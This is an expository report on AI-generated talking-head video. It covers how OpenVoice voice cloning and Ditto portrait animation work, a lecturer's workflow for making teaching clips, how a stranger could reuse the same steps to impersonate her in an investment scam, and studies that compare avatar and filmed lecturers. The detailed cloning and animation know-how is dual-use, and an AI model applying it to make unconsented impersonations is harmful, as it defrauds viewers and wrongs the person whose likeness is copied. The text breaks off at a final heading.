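# Synthetic speaking video: teaching uses, misuse, and the responses of detection, labelling and consent

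## What synthetic speaking video is

Synthetic speaking video is video in which software generates or alters a person's face and speech so that the person appears to say given words. Teachers use it to produce and translate lessons. Other people use it, often with the same programs, to impersonate someone, steal money or spread false political messages.

Suppose a university lecturer gives one of these programs her photograph, a short recording of her voice and a script. The program produces a clip in which she welcomes students to a statistics course and tells them when the first assignment is due. A stranger then copies her photograph from the department's website, takes her voice from a recorded talk, and writes a script in which she recommends a trading scheme. The program produces this clip in the same way. She never spoke the sentences in either clip aloud, and a viewer could not tell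 from the pixels which clip she wanted.

The figure in the first clip is an avatar lecturer, a synthetic speaking figure that presents teaching material. This one copies a real teacher, but others have invented faces. The stranger took the lecturer's likeness, the features by which people recognise her, chiefly her face and voice. Voice cloning uses a recording of her to generate speech that sounds like her, and it is usually a separate step from making the picture. Most of the face-animation programs described below start from a finished audio track, which may be a human recording or cloned speech.

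### The kinds of technique

Face swapping puts one person's face on another person's performance. It needs footage of the performer and pictures of the person whose face will appear. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, describe the result as keeping the identity of the person in the pictures and the performer's pose, expression, lighting and background. In one early neural-network design, a program learns to compress pictures of two people, say Anna and Ben, with one shared encoder E, and to rebuild each face with a separate decoder, D_A for Anna and D_B for Ben. Since the encoder serves both people, it captures what their pictures have in common, and each decoder supplies one identity. To make the swap, the program passes a frame of Ben through the shared encoder and then through Anna's decoder. The output, D_A(E(frame of Ben)), is Anna's face with Ben's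 expression. This design needed new training for every new pair of people. According to *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, later systems such as SimSwap work on faces absent from their training data.

In the reverse technique, which researchers call reenactment, the face belongs to the person in the original picture or video, while the expressions and head movements come from a "driving" video of somebody else. *Why Fake?* credits a system called Face2Face with pioneering this. Both techniques need an actor to perform on camera what the victim or client will appear to do.

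Re-editing the lips requires no actor. The software takes existing footage of a person talking and a new audio track, and redraws the mouth to match the new sound. The speaker's gestures, glances at the notes and the lecture hall in the background stay as they were recorded, so the technique suits dubbing an existing lecture into another language.

Animating a still portrait needs even less source material, just one image and an audio track. The result is called a talking portrait, and both of the lecturer's clips are of this kind. The program has no recording of her movements, so it has to predict from the sound how her head and face should move, and draw every frame accordingly. *BabelFake* (2026), a multilingual collection of fakes for testing detectors, distinguishes lip re-editing, which changes a mouth, from portrait animation, which synthesises an entire facial performance.

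A whole scene, including the room, the body and the face, can be generated from a written description, without a picture of anyone. Current video generators also accept images, existing video, audio and camera movements as inputs, as Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) see this as a shift in the threat from tampering with evidence to fabricating events. They also point out that actual productions mix methods, so the five kinds are best treated as techniques that can be used together. One clip may combine a generated face with ordinary compositing and a lot of retouching.

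### From Video Rewrite to live avatars

Over three decades, the material a program needs from the person shown has fallen from minutes or hours of footage to a single picture.

Video Rewrite, a 1997 system, cut eight minutes of footage of a woman reading a fairy tale into short clips, each covering three successive speech sounds. It chose the clips whose mouth shapes best fitted a new soundtrack and stitched those mouths into background footage of the same woman. The eight minutes contained only about 1,700 of the roughly 19,000 three-sound combinations that occur naturally, so the program had to use a near match 31% of the time. Its developers also tried it on two minutes of archive film of John F. Kennedy. Exact matches fell to 6% and the lips sometimes fluttered, but the system produced video of him saying that he had never met Forrest Gump. Kennedy was dead and could not consent, so the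 technique has raised the problem of consent from the start.

Neural networks replaced the cutting and pasting, but at first they needed more data. Systems that made Barack Obama appear to say new words typically required a few hours of footage of him, according to Prajwal, Namboodiri and colleagues (2020) in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need*. Their program, Wav2Lip, alters any speaker's lips to match any voice without further training. Earlier programs that worked for any speaker did well on still images but badly on moving video, where viewers can notice a mismatch of a twentieth to a tenth of a second. Prajwal and colleagues attributed this to training the programs to reproduce the whole face. The lips account for less than 4% of the error in that task, so errors there were barely penalised. They added a second network, already trained on real videos to detect whether lips and sound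 match, and penalised the lip-generating network whenever the second one found a mismatch. This second network was right about 91% of the time, compared with 56% for its counterpart in the best earlier system.

On an automatic measure of synchrony, Wav2Lip's results were about level with real video, but human viewers rated them somewhat lower. For videos dubbed with machine-translated synthetic speech, as a translated lecture would be, 14 evaluators rated the synchrony of Wav2Lip's two versions at 3.85 and 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.83 for the untranslated originals.

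SadTalker (Zhang, Cun and colleagues, 2023) worked from a single photograph instead of footage. It generated head movements and blinks as well as lip movements. When 20 participants compared its clips with those of five other programs, it received 54.8% of the votes for overall naturalness. However, each face kept the same emotion throughout, and the teeth sometimes looked wrong. Wav2Lip and SadTalker are both old systems by 2026 standards, but they still appear as reference points in newer work.

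Speaking video can now be generated fast enough for live conversation. *Avatar Forcing* (2026) describes a portrait that reacts to a user's speech and head movements with a delay of roughly half a second. *OmniMate* (2026) generates picture, speech and sound effects together in real time, so it needs no separate audio track. Such avatars no longer need a data centre. In *AVTR-1*, Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues (2026) released a system that turns one portrait into a live conversation partner, with a separate voice program supplying the words. It generated video at 1.24 times playback speed on an RTX 4060 Ti, a graphics card sold for home computers, and at 0.97 times on an RTX 3060 Ti, just short of real time. The system adds 0.3 to 0.7 seconds to each reply.

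The reduction in how much source material these systems need changed rather little for public figures, since Kennedy's two minutes were already in the archive. It matters for people like the lecturer, who has one photograph on a staff page and perhaps a recorded talk, which would have been too little for the earlier systems to work well.

### The word "deepfake"

Technical writers often define "deepfake" by the method used to make it. Li and colleagues call the shared-encoder face swap the original DeepFake technique, and apply the word to any creation or manipulation of faces with deep generative models, the neural networks that produce images. By this definition, the lecturer's welcome to her students is a deepfake, even though there is nothing wrong with it. Others define the word by its effect. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues require that a deepfake be plausible enough to create "a credible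 false impression about who did what, when, or where", and that AI contributed materially to making it.

The same researcher can use the word in both senses. Gazis, the first author cited for that definition, also led *Synthetic Media in Multilingual MOOCs* (Gazis, Chamalidou and colleagues, 2026), a review of teaching in massive open online courses. The review uses the term "deepfake tutors" and states that it refers there to educational uses, not malicious ones. The ambiguity is understandable, because teaching and deceptive uses rely on the same technical methods, but it causes trouble in an argument about legitimate use. The word does not distinguish the lecturer's video from the stranger's if it covers every synthetic speaking video, and limiting it to malicious ones means finding out what the maker intended before applying it.

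In this report, a deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that would falsely pass as authentic. The EU's AI Act has its own legal definition, which matters for the labelling rules. Whether a clip is a deepfake depends on what a viewer would take it to be, regardless of the maker's motives. If the lecturer posts her welcome without a notice and students take it for a recording, it is a deepfake, even though she made it herself and every word is correct. If she adds a notice that nobody could miss, it is an ordinary synthetic speaking video. A clip with an invented face can also be a deepfake if viewers would believe that a camera had filmed a real person.

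### Impersonation, fraud and disinformation

People can use such clips for impersonation, fraud and disinformation. Impersonation is passing oneself or a recording off as a particular real person. Fraud is deceiving someone to obtain money or some other advantage. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive people.

The first two occur together in the stranger's clip, and public discussion and some of the literature tend to group them. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues sort deepfakes by intent into identity substitution, event fabrication and contextual distortion (true footage reframed by synthetic overlays, selective edits or deceptive narration). They list fraud under identity substitution, next to impersonation, which suits cases where a criminal uses a known person's face but works less well when there is no identity to substitute.

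A synthetic video can deceive people without impersonating anyone. If a computer-generated "cardiologist" who doesn't exist recommends a useless supplement, the video is fraud because buyers lose money, but it impersonates no real doctor. If the same figure tells a false story about a hospital and an election, with nothing for sale, the video is disinformation and, on most understandings, not fraud. Conversely, if somebody publishes a statistics lesson using a lecturer's face and voice without asking her, and lets students believe she recorded it, that is impersonation, even if the lesson is accurate and the students pay nothing.

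The distinctions matter because a remedy for one of these wrongs can miss another. For example, a rule that protects people's likenesses gives the lecturer a complaint against the stranger but doesn't cover the cardiologist, at least if the face resembles no one in particular.

### Four questions

Since the technique does not settle whether a use is legitimate, four questions apply to every case:

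1. Whose likeness is it?
2. Did they agree to this use?
3. Is the viewer told?
4. Is what is said true?

The lecturer's two clips are easy to judge because the answers are all good for the welcome and all bad for the investment clip. The welcome shows her likeness with her agreement, she can put a notice at the start, and the assignment is due on the day she names. The investment clip uses her likeness without her agreement, hides how it was made, and promotes a scheme that we assume does not exist. Most of the difficulty comes from cases with some good answers and some bad ones, such as the accurate lesson that she never authorised.

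Agreement to one use of a person's face does not cover every other use. A lecturer who lets her university animate her photograph for one welcome message has not agreed to a full course of such videos, or to a course that continues after she has left. When the face is invented, there is usually nobody to ask, so the remaining questions are what viewers learn about the clip and whether its content is true.

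Developers of these tools considered early on how viewers would know that a video is synthetic. Prajwal and colleagues, who released Wav2Lip's code, strongly suggested that anything made with it should "unambiguously present itself as synthetic", but people who use the code can ignore this request. Zhang and colleagues wrote that SadTalker's videos would carry visible and invisible watermarks.

A speaking video contains two claims. One is in the script, for instance that a scheme pays 12% a year. The other, implied by the face and voice, is that the person shown said it. A notice that the clip is synthetic can correct the implied claim, but a false claim in the script is still false. The question about truth therefore concerns the script, while the question about telling viewers concerns the clip's origin.

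None of the four is about whether AI made the video. A detector is software that estimates whether AI generated or altered a recording. A perfect detector would correctly flag both of the lecturer's clips, but somebody would still have to ask her, or check what she signed, to learn that she wanted only one of them.

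## A lecture avatar made from a photograph and a script

The lecturer could make her welcome clip with free software. *Talking Slide Avatars*, by Xinxing Wu (2026), describes a workflow that combines two open-source programs. OpenVoice turns a script into speech, and Ditto-TalkingHead (Ditto) animates a portrait to match it. Wu, who teaches at Kentucky State University, wanted something between slides alone and a full lecture video. Slides posted online lack the teacher's voice and face, while a filmed lecture includes both but has to be recorded again whenever the course changes.

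The workflow has four stages. The lecturer writes a short script, perhaps fifty words for a 20-second clip. OpenVoice turns the script into audio, using either a stock voice or, if she supplies a sample, a voice close to her own. Ditto combines the audio with her portrait to make a video, which she then places in PowerPoint, Google Slides or a web page. OpenVoice and Ditto run on Google Colab, which provides remote computers through a browser, so she doesn't need a powerful machine. Because the stages are independent, she can change the script next semester and keep the same portrait and voice.

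### From script to speech

*OpenVoice* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) splits voice cloning into two steps. A stock voice reads the script, and a converter then makes the recording sound like the lecturer. Qin, Zhao and colleagues reasoned that a program which must learn every voice in every language and mood at once needs an enormous collection of carefully labelled recordings. It is much easier to build a program that reads text aloud well in one fixed voice.

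The stock voice is called the base speaker. Qin and colleagues trained theirs on about 30,000 sentences from four speakers, one each of American English, British English, Chinese and Japanese. The converter changes only the tone colour, the quality that lets a listener tell two people apart even when they say the same sentence in the same way. The researchers trained the converter on 300,000 recordings of 20,000 people.

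Write a recording as X(L, S, T), where L is the language, S is the style (emotion, accent, rhythm, pauses and intonation) and T is the tone colour. The base speaker's reading of the script is X(L_b, S_b, T_b), with b for base. The lecturer's sample is X(L_r, S_r, T_r), with r for reference. The conversion then runs as follows:

1. A small network reduces each recording to a list of numbers that describes its tone colour: v(T_b) for the base speaker and v(T_r) for the lecturer. Such a list is called a speaker embedding.
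2. An encoder turns the base speaker's reading into features Y(L_b, S_b, T_b), a numerical description of the sound over time.
3. A chain of reversible operations, known as a normalising flow, takes these features together with v(T_b) and strips out the tone colour. This leaves Z(L_b, S_b).
4. The same chain runs backwards, now with v(T_r), and adds the lecturer's tone colour. The result is Y(L_b, S_b, T_r).
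5. A decoder turns these features into sound, X(L_b, S_b, T_r).

The method depends on Z containing no trace of the speaker. During training, the program also converts the text of each recording into phonetic symbols and computes features from those symbols alone, so the features contain no information about anybody's voice. Training pushes Z towards these features by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The flow receives a description of the tone colour but not of the accent or mood, which makes it less likely to remove those as well.

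In the formula, only T_r comes from the lecturer. Her accent, rhythm and pauses are part of S_r, which the converter ignores. If she has a strong Glaswegian accent, the clip will have her tone colour but the base speaker's accent. Students who have never met her won't notice, but her colleagues might. Qin and colleagues point out that a person can replace the base speaker by reading the text aloud in any style they like, leaving only the tone colour to the converter.

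A short sample is enough because the program uses it only to compute v(T_r) and needs no further training on her voice. On an A10G, a graphics card for data centres, OpenVoice took 85 milliseconds to generate one second of speech, so a 20-second script would take under two seconds. The quality of the copies is harder to judge because Qin and colleagues published audio samples instead of scores. They argue that scores from different studies are not comparable, since the test voices differ. They report that the converter preserved the style of a thousand varied test sentences, except in rare cases where it slightly flattened the emotion.

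Newer voice programs go further than OpenVoice. *X-Voice* (2026) clones a voice across 30 languages without needing a transcript of the sample, which would suit a translated course. *HeyGen Voice* (2026), from a company that sells avatar videos, takes the voice from the sample but the delivery and room sound from the picture. Most cloning systems copy the sample's acoustics along with the voice, so a lecturer cloned from a phone recording sounds as if she is on the phone, even when the picture shows her in a studio. In a blind test, people who cloned their own voices preferred HeyGen's model to one commercial rival in 62% of votes and to another in 54%.

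### From speech to a moving face

*Ditto* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) takes the finished audio and one photograph. It predicts only how the face moves, and a separate component draws the frames. Several earlier programs instead generated more or less the whole of every frame from the sound, in a compressed form.

This works because faces move in similar ways even though they look different. A network called the motion extractor takes a picture of a face and describes it in four parts:

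- c, the positions of 21 points in three dimensions that describe the shape of this particular face in a neutral pose;
- δ, the shifts of those points that make up the current expression;
- R, the rotation of the head;
- t, the displacement of the head from its standard position.

The last three together are the motion, m = (δ, R, t). The network learned where to place the 21 points, so they are not anatomical landmarks such as the tip of the nose. There are 63 expression numbers, three coordinates for each point. Li and colleagues found out what they do by changing one at a time and looking at the resulting picture. The 58th opens the mouth, and the 34th opens and closes the right eye.

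Suppose the lecturer's photograph shows her smiling, with her head tilted. The extractor computes c_ref, δ_ref, R_ref and t_ref from it, where "ref" marks values from the reference photograph. The smile is in δ_ref, the tilt is in R_ref, and the shape of her face is in c_ref. The program can then keep c_ref and replace the rest.

The replacement has to come from the audio. HuBERT, a network trained on large amounts of speech, converts the audio into a series of features a, aligned with the frames of the video. A second network then generates the motion by diffusion, a method in which a program learns to remove noise and can then produce realistic data from noise alone.

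In training, Li and colleagues took stretches of real motion from about 50 hours of broadcast video of 330 people. Call one such stretch m_0. They added random noise to it in an amount set by a step number n, which gave a spoiled version m_n, and trained the network P to recover the original. The training objective is

L_noise = average of ‖m_0 − P(m_n, C, n)‖²

where the double bars with the square stand for the sum of squared differences, and the average runs over the training examples and noise levels. The smaller L_noise is, the closer the network's guesses are to how people really moved. C is the set of conditions that the network receives as guidance: the audio features a, the state of the eyes e (how open they are and where the pupils sit), an emotion label s for the whole clip, the face shape c_ref, and a starting motion m_ref.

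Each condition supplies information that the sound cannot. For example, the network needs e because speech has little bearing on when a person blinks. The face shape is included because motion and identity do not separate perfectly. When Li and colleagues left it out, an automatic lip-sync score fell from 8.07 to 6.93.

Two further terms complete the objective:

L = L_noise + L_smooth + L_start

L_smooth = ‖m̂′ − m′‖² + ‖m̂″ − m″‖²

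Here m̂ is the predicted motion and m is the real motion. One prime marks velocity, the change from frame to frame, and two primes mark acceleration, the change in velocity. The loss therefore penalises jitter even when the head reaches all the right positions. L_start penalises a gap between the starting motion and the first generated frame.

Li and colleagues also had to keep adjusting the weights of different groups of movements, such as lips and head pose, during training. With fixed weights, the face hardly moved and the lip-sync score fell to 0.29.

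To make the lecturer's clip, the program starts with pure noise and has the network remove it in several rounds, guided by the audio. This produces a new motion (δ̂, R̂, t̂) for every frame. The starting noise is random, so the same script and photograph can give somewhat different nods each time.

The renderer, G, then draws the frames. It needs the positions of the 21 points in the photograph and in the new frame:

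x_ref = c_ref R_ref + δ_ref + t_ref

x̂ = c_ref R̂ + δ̂ + t̂

The same c_ref appears in both lines, which is how the face stays hers. Another network has already extracted appearance features f_ref from the photograph, covering such things as skin, hair and texture. The renderer works out how to warp these features so that the points move from x_ref to x̂, and produces the frame

Î = G(f_ref, x_ref, x̂).

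Everything visible comes from one photograph, so the renderer must make up whatever the photograph hides, such as the teeth behind closed lips.

The eyes had to be corrected separately because, in early tests, the gaze was tied to the head and drifted away from the viewer whenever the avatar turned. Li and colleagues filmed an actor who turned his head while looking steadily at the camera, measured how his eyes compensated, and added that compensation to the generated motion.

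Ten people compared Ditto's clips with clips from three other programs. Ditto won 84% of its comparisons on visual quality and 81% on lip synchronisation, but only 49% on the naturalness of expressions and head movements, where two of the other programs did better. Li and colleagues suspect that their compact description of motion loses some of the quick, fine movements. The study used only five pairs of image and audio, so the percentages are rough.

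### A 20-second clip in numbers

Ditto works at 25 frames per second, so a 20-second welcome has 20 × 25 = 500 frames. Each frame needs one motion vector of 265 numbers, of which 63 describe the expression and the rest describe the head's position and rotation. Rotation needs so many numbers because the program stores each angle as a choice among many small ranges. The motion vectors for the whole welcome contain 500 × 265 = 132,500 numbers.

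A frame of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 786,432 numbers, and 500 frames contain about 393 million. The finished video therefore contains roughly 3,000 times as many numbers as the diffusion network predicts.

The network was trained on stretches of 80 frames, or 3.2 seconds. The 500-frame clip therefore needs at least seven stretches, and in practice somewhat more, because neighbouring stretches overlap and the program blends them, giving most weight to the frames near the middle of each. Li and colleagues cut the rounds of noise removal from 50 to 10 per stretch with little loss. The lip-sync score was 8.07 with 50 rounds and 8.11 with 10, while real video scored 8.04, so at this level the score no longer distinguishes real from generated speech.

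On an A100, another data-centre card, Ditto took 0.635 seconds to compute each second of video, or about 13 seconds for the lecturer's clip. In the same test, three programs that ran diffusion on the images themselves took 36 to 57 seconds per second of video, so the lecturer's clip would take them 12 to 19 minutes.

### What changed in 2026

It hardly matters whether the computer takes 13 seconds or a few minutes to make a recorded welcome message, but speed matters when the avatar has to answer somebody. Ditto was already fast enough for that in 2024 on an A100, with a delay of about 0.4 seconds before the first frame.

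Other newer systems besides AVTR-1 also run on a home computer. In *EmbodiedHead*, Zhang, Shen and Li (2026) report 59 frames per second on a single RTX 3090, including the time taken to draw the picture. Their network learns a nearly straight path from noise to motion and needs only four steps. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy Avatar Meets Low-Rank Caching*, reach 32 frames per second on an RTX 4090 and let the user choose an emotion. A stand-in avatar, trained once on one person, performs the speech with that emotion, and a second model transfers the performance to any portrait the user supplies.

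Some avatars can now also react to the person speaking to them. A talking portrait made with Ditto responds only to its own audio track, so it would not react to a student's question. An earlier interactive system needed upcoming parts of the conversation before it could generate a movement, and lagged by 3.4 seconds. *Avatar Forcing* reduces the delay to half a second by using almost entirely past input, but that figure was measured on an H100, a high-end data-centre card, and excludes audio processing time.

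Teaching an avatar to react is harder than teaching it to move its lips, because there is no single correct response to a smile. The developers used pairs of examples, each containing a person's real reaction in a filmed conversation and the motion generated by a model given only the avatar's own speech. They trained the system towards the real reaction. More than 80% of the 42 participants' judgements on overall quality favoured the result over the earlier system.

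EmbodiedHead handles listening more simply, by marking each frame +1 for speaking or −1 for listening, depending on whether the sound comes from the chatbot or the user's microphone. Without the marker, the avatar sometimes opened its mouth while the user was talking.

Length was the other limit. Programs usually generate long videos in chunks, each based on earlier ones, so a small flaw can carry forward until the face no longer looks like the same person. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar-Forever*, trained their model to recover from this. They damaged an early chunk, let the model generate four more from it, and then corrected the next chunk, after the damage had spread. The system produces video of 768 by 512 pixels at 27.2 frames per second on an H100, slightly faster than playback, and has no built-in limit on length. The longest example runs for more than 11 minutes, but the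 systematic comparisons with other programs stop at 30 seconds, so the evidence for stability over a whole lecture is one good demonstration.

These speeds are not directly comparable because the systems draw different amounts of the body at different resolutions, and their developers timed different parts of the process.

For a teacher, the most important difference between a scripted avatar and a conversational one is who writes the words. In Wu's workflow, the lecturer has read every sentence before her avatar speaks it. If she connects her likeness to a chatbot that answers students live, she agrees in advance to sentences that nobody has written yet. Her students may hear a wrong deadline in her voice, and she may never find out. Wu does not cover conversational avatars.

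### Wu's rules for the classroom

Wu recommends clips of 10 to 30 seconds for opening a lecture, marking a transition, explaining an assignment, or repeating a main point at the end, and advises against using them for long explanations. Short clips hold attention, take less time to generate, and give viewers less time to notice faults in the animation. Avatar-Forever and similar systems weaken the last two reasons, but the first rests on research into instructional video and does not depend on how good the software is.

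He suggests a clear, evenly lit, front-facing portrait and a voice with a moderate, natural pace. A slightly stylised, obviously artificial avatar may serve better than one made as realistic as possible, because a face that is almost convincing can distract or unsettle viewers. Its appearance also settles one of the four questions, since students who see a drawn face will not take it for a recording.

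The rules on likeness are stricter. Teachers should use only images and voices that are their own, openly licensed, documented as public domain, used with consent, or synthetic and not identifiable as a real person. A reference recording for voice cloning should be the teacher's own, openly licensed, or covered by explicit consent. Wu notes that using open-source code does not give anyone a right to the faces and voices they put into it.

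Clips should also carry a visible label and come with captions or a transcript. In his table of guidelines, he asks for a label "where appropriate", but in his discussion of consent he says without qualification that teaching clips should have one. The second version is safer, because a teacher might think a label unnecessary on realistic clips of herself, which students are most likely to mistake for recordings.

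Wu states that he ran no classroom experiment and claims no measured gain in learning. He presents the rules as design advice and proposes comparing static slides, narration without a face, filmed teachers and avatars. Other researchers have run similar experiments with synthetic lecturers. Until someone tests this workflow, the argument for it is that it saves a teacher some recording time.

### The same steps in an impersonation

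A stranger could follow the same steps to make a clip in which the lecturer appears to recommend a trading scheme. The table compares the two clips.

| Stage | The lecturer's welcome | The stranger's investment clip | What the software receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Course information that she wrote | A recommendation she never made | Text |
| Voice sample | A recording she supplies | A recorded talk, taken without asking | An audio file |
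| Speech | Base speech, then conversion of tone colour | The same | Text and audio |
| Portrait | Her staff photograph, used by her | The same photograph, copied from the website | An image file |
| Animation | Predicted motion, then rendering | The same | Image and audio |
| Publication | On a slide, with a label | In an advertisement, without one | Nothing; its work is over |

The clips differ in permission, script and disclosure, and the software checks none of these. OpenVoice computes a speaker embedding from any recording of a voice, and the calculation is the same whether the speaker is running the program or doesn't know it exists. Its developers tested it on the voices of celebrities and game characters as well as anonymous people. Ditto needs an image and an audio file, and neither contains a record of consent. The training objectives reward natural sound, accurate motion and smoothness,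 and have no term for whether the person agreed.

It would also be hard to add a useful check at any single stage. The speech program receives the script but not the portrait, while the animation program receives the portrait and only the audio of the script. A test of whether the face and voice belong to the same person would pass both clips, since each uses the lecturer's own face and voice. A filter on the script might stop some crude investment pitches, but it could not detect a false assignment deadline without access to the course calendar.

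Permission is even harder to verify, because the photograph may be the same file whether or not the person consented. A company that runs avatar software on its own servers can require proof of consent before it makes a video. Wu's workflow has no outside party to require that proof, and his rules on consent are instructions to the teacher.

Disclosure is the one item that the software could help with, by stamping a label on every clip it generates. The label would appear on both the welcome and the investment pitch, and would at least warn people who see the pitch. But anyone who can edit open-source code can remove the part that adds the label.

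Separating the stages makes the workflow convenient, but it also makes a legitimate clip easy to turn into an illegitimate one. Once the lecturer's photograph and voice sample are in a shared folder, a new clip needs only a new script. A colleague could edit the script and rerun the same programs to update a deadline with her approval, or to make her appear to announce a policy she opposes.

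## Experiments with synthetic lecturers

Wu left open whether students learn as much from an avatar lecturer as from a filmed one. In *Comparing human-made and AI-generated teaching videos*, Netland, von Dzengelevski and colleagues (2025) studied this question using four short videos from a management course at ETH Zurich. The topics were 5S (a method for keeping a workplace tidy), TRIZ (a method for solving technical problems), just-in-time production, and the economic order quantity (a formula for how many items to order at once). A different teacher presented each video.

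For the AI versions, ChatGPT 3.5 wrote new scripts and two image generators made the illustrations. The program Movio, now HeyGen, turned one photograph of each original teacher into an avatar with an AI voice. The staff only wrote prompts, checked for errors and edited. All eight videos ran about two and a half to three and a half minutes.

The 447 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. One group alternated between human-made and AI videos, and the other watched the same topics with the versions swapped. After each video, participants scored nine statements (for example, that the video was engaging) from 1 to 5. At the end they took a 12-question exam, with three questions on each topic.

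The human-made videos received an average rating of 4.17 and the AI videos 4.03. With topic, education and a few other factors held constant, the gap was 0.16 points, or 0.23 standard deviations, which is small but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Exam scores hardly differed, with participants correctly answering an average of 1.24 of the three questions after a human-made video and 1.23 after an AI one (p = 0.69).

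These averages combine opposite preferences on different topics. Participants rated the AI version higher for 5S and just-in-time production, by about 0.15 points, and lower for TRIZ and the order quantity, by 0.30 and 0.36. Yet they did slightly better on the order quantity in the exam after watching the AI video. Across the experiment, ratings and exam scores were practically uncorrelated (−0.02), so the ratings are a poor guide to which videos taught people more.

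Script, pictures, voice and face all changed at once, so a good ChatGPT script could have made up for a dull avatar, or a good avatar for a dull script. A pilot at Emory University was better designed to separate these effects. According to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *When AI Helps Students Learn & When It Doesn’t*, a graduate and ChatGPT each wrote a course on the database language SQL, and the graduate and an avatar each presented both courses. With about 70 students, though, the pilot could only detect fairly large differences.

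The ETH study's sample is another weakness. Netland and colleagues initially recruited 955 people but excluded more than half for not completing the survey or failing attention checks. Among those who remained, people who said they already knew the subject did worse in the exam, which would be odd if everyone had answered carefully.

### Other comparisons with filmed teachers

Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar-Özhan (2024), in *Video Lectures With AI-Generated Instructors*, kept the script and slides the same and changed only the presenter. At a Turkish university, 52 students watched two ten-minute lectures on gamification by a lecturer they didn't know, while 48 watched a stock avatar deliver them. On an engagement scale from 15 to 105, the avatar group scored 46.77 and the lecturer's group 59.46. The two groups scored almost the same on a ten-question test, at 7.29 and 7.35.

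That engagement gap is about 0.8 standard deviations, more than three times the gap in the ETH ratings. Different questions probably explain part of the difference. Netland and colleagues mostly asked whether a video was clear, informative and well paced, while the Turkish scale also measures whether viewers empathise and identify with the teacher, and the gap was largest on empathy. The avatar's voice, which one student compared to a car's navigation system, didn't help either.

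In *Adult learners' recall and recognition performance and affective feedback* (2024), Li, Barry and Cukurova worked with Synthesia, a company that sells avatar videos, on a food hygiene lesson. They assigned 400 working adults to watch a filmed instructor, watch an avatar or read the script, and tested them half an hour later. Neither recall nor recognition differed significantly between the groups, and viewers described the instructor and the avatar in similar terms. An earlier study of 83 adults, *Generative AI for learning* (2023), also reported similar learning from both kinds of video. Its avatar matched the instructor's age, gender and race.

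In one experiment, students who watched an AI video remembered more of the material. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From recorded to AI-generated instructional videos*, taught English words to 76 students in western China. The AI group was no better or worse at applying what it had learned, and reported less social presence, the sense that another person is there. As in Zurich, AI had also written the lecture text, so the avatar may not be the reason the students remembered more.

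In *Teaching online with an artificial pedagogical agent as a teacher*, Herbert and Dołżycka gave 133 students the same Synthesia avatar as lecturer for a nine-minute introduction to brain imaging, and varied whether avatars also represented the students and their classmates. The study had no filmed teacher for comparison. Students who had paid more attention to the lecturer did better in the quiz, but attentive students would probably do better with any lecturer, so this does not show that the avatar helped.

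### What "no significant difference" means

A p-value of 0.69 means that if both kinds of video taught equally well, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 69% of the time. The data therefore give no good reason to believe in a difference, but they do not prove that there is none. A very small experiment will usually produce "no significant difference" even when one method is clearly worse. To argue for equality, researchers have to decide how large a gap would matter and then show that the true gap is almost certainly smaller.

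The table below shows the test scores converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is a rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and the spread of the scores. It gives the range of true differences that would fit the data reasonably well.

| Experiment | Filmed teacher | Avatar | Difference | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management videos, Zurich | 41.3 | 41.0 | −0.3 | −2.8 to +2.1 |
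| Gamification lectures, Turkey | 73.5 | 72.9 | −0.6 | −7.6 to +6.4 |
| Food hygiene, recall | 56.5 | 52.3 | −4.2 | −11.3 to +2.9 |
| Food hygiene, recognition | 60.1 | 63.1 | +3.0 | −1.2 to +7.2 |

The Zurich range is narrow, but the exam was insensitive. Each question had four options, so guessing alone would score 25, and participants scored only about 16 points above that. The Turkish students gained roughly 18 points from their lectures, and the data do not rule out that the avatar reduced this gain by 7 or 8 points. In the food hygiene lesson, recall could have been 11 points worse with the avatar. Xu and colleagues based their minimum sample size on an effect of 0.8 standard deviations, so their finding of no difference in applying the words mainly rules out a large difference.

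On this evidence, avatars are unlikely to seriously reduce how much people remember from a short lesson, but they could still moderately reduce or increase it.

### Avatar against voice alone

A lecturer who doesn't want to film herself can also talk over her slides. None of these experiments included a group that heard a voice without seeing a face, so they don't show whether the avatar is worth adding.

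The closest evidence comes from the food hygiene experiment, where readers scored about as well as viewers. Readers finished in 6 minutes on average, compared with 7.7 for those who watched the avatar and 9.7 for those who watched the filmed instructor, whose video was longer. Most participants still said they preferred video. One of the eight students in the Turkish focus group, who had all seen both versions of the lectures, thought the avatar's lecture "would be more effective without the animation".

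Research on real teachers is also mixed. Arkün-Kocadere and Çağlar-Özhan cite a study in which 4,466 online learners liked seeing the instructor's face but didn't need it throughout. In another study they cite, students did better with voice-over when a course mainly taught facts, and with a visible teacher at a whiteboard when it mainly taught procedures. Wu also notes that a visible instructor does not automatically improve learning.

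Herbert and Dołżycka summarise reviews of on-screen agents of all kinds, including cartoon figures. Adding an agent tends to improve learning a little, and in one review, visually elaborate agents worked no better than simple ones. So if a face helps, it may not need to be realistic.

### A copy of the students' own teacher

The ETH avatars copied real teachers, but the participants had never met them. For these viewers, the faces might as well have been invented.

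*Student Reactions to AI-Replicant Professor in an Econ 101 Teaching Video* describes an October 2023 study in which 97 first-year students at the University of Murcia in Spain watched an avatar of their own professor explain elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a price change. They rated the video 5.90 out of 7 on average. However, no group watched a stranger's avatar or a real recording of the professor, and nobody took a test afterwards. The students may have liked the video because they knew the face, or because it was a short, clear explanation of something they had to learn anyway.

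To find out whether students learn more from a copy of their own teacher than from an invented lecturer, researchers would have to compare the two using the same script, voice quality and notice. None of the experiments above did this, so a university that wants to copy its staff instead of using stock faces has no direct evidence that students will learn more.

### Telling students that the lecturer is synthetic

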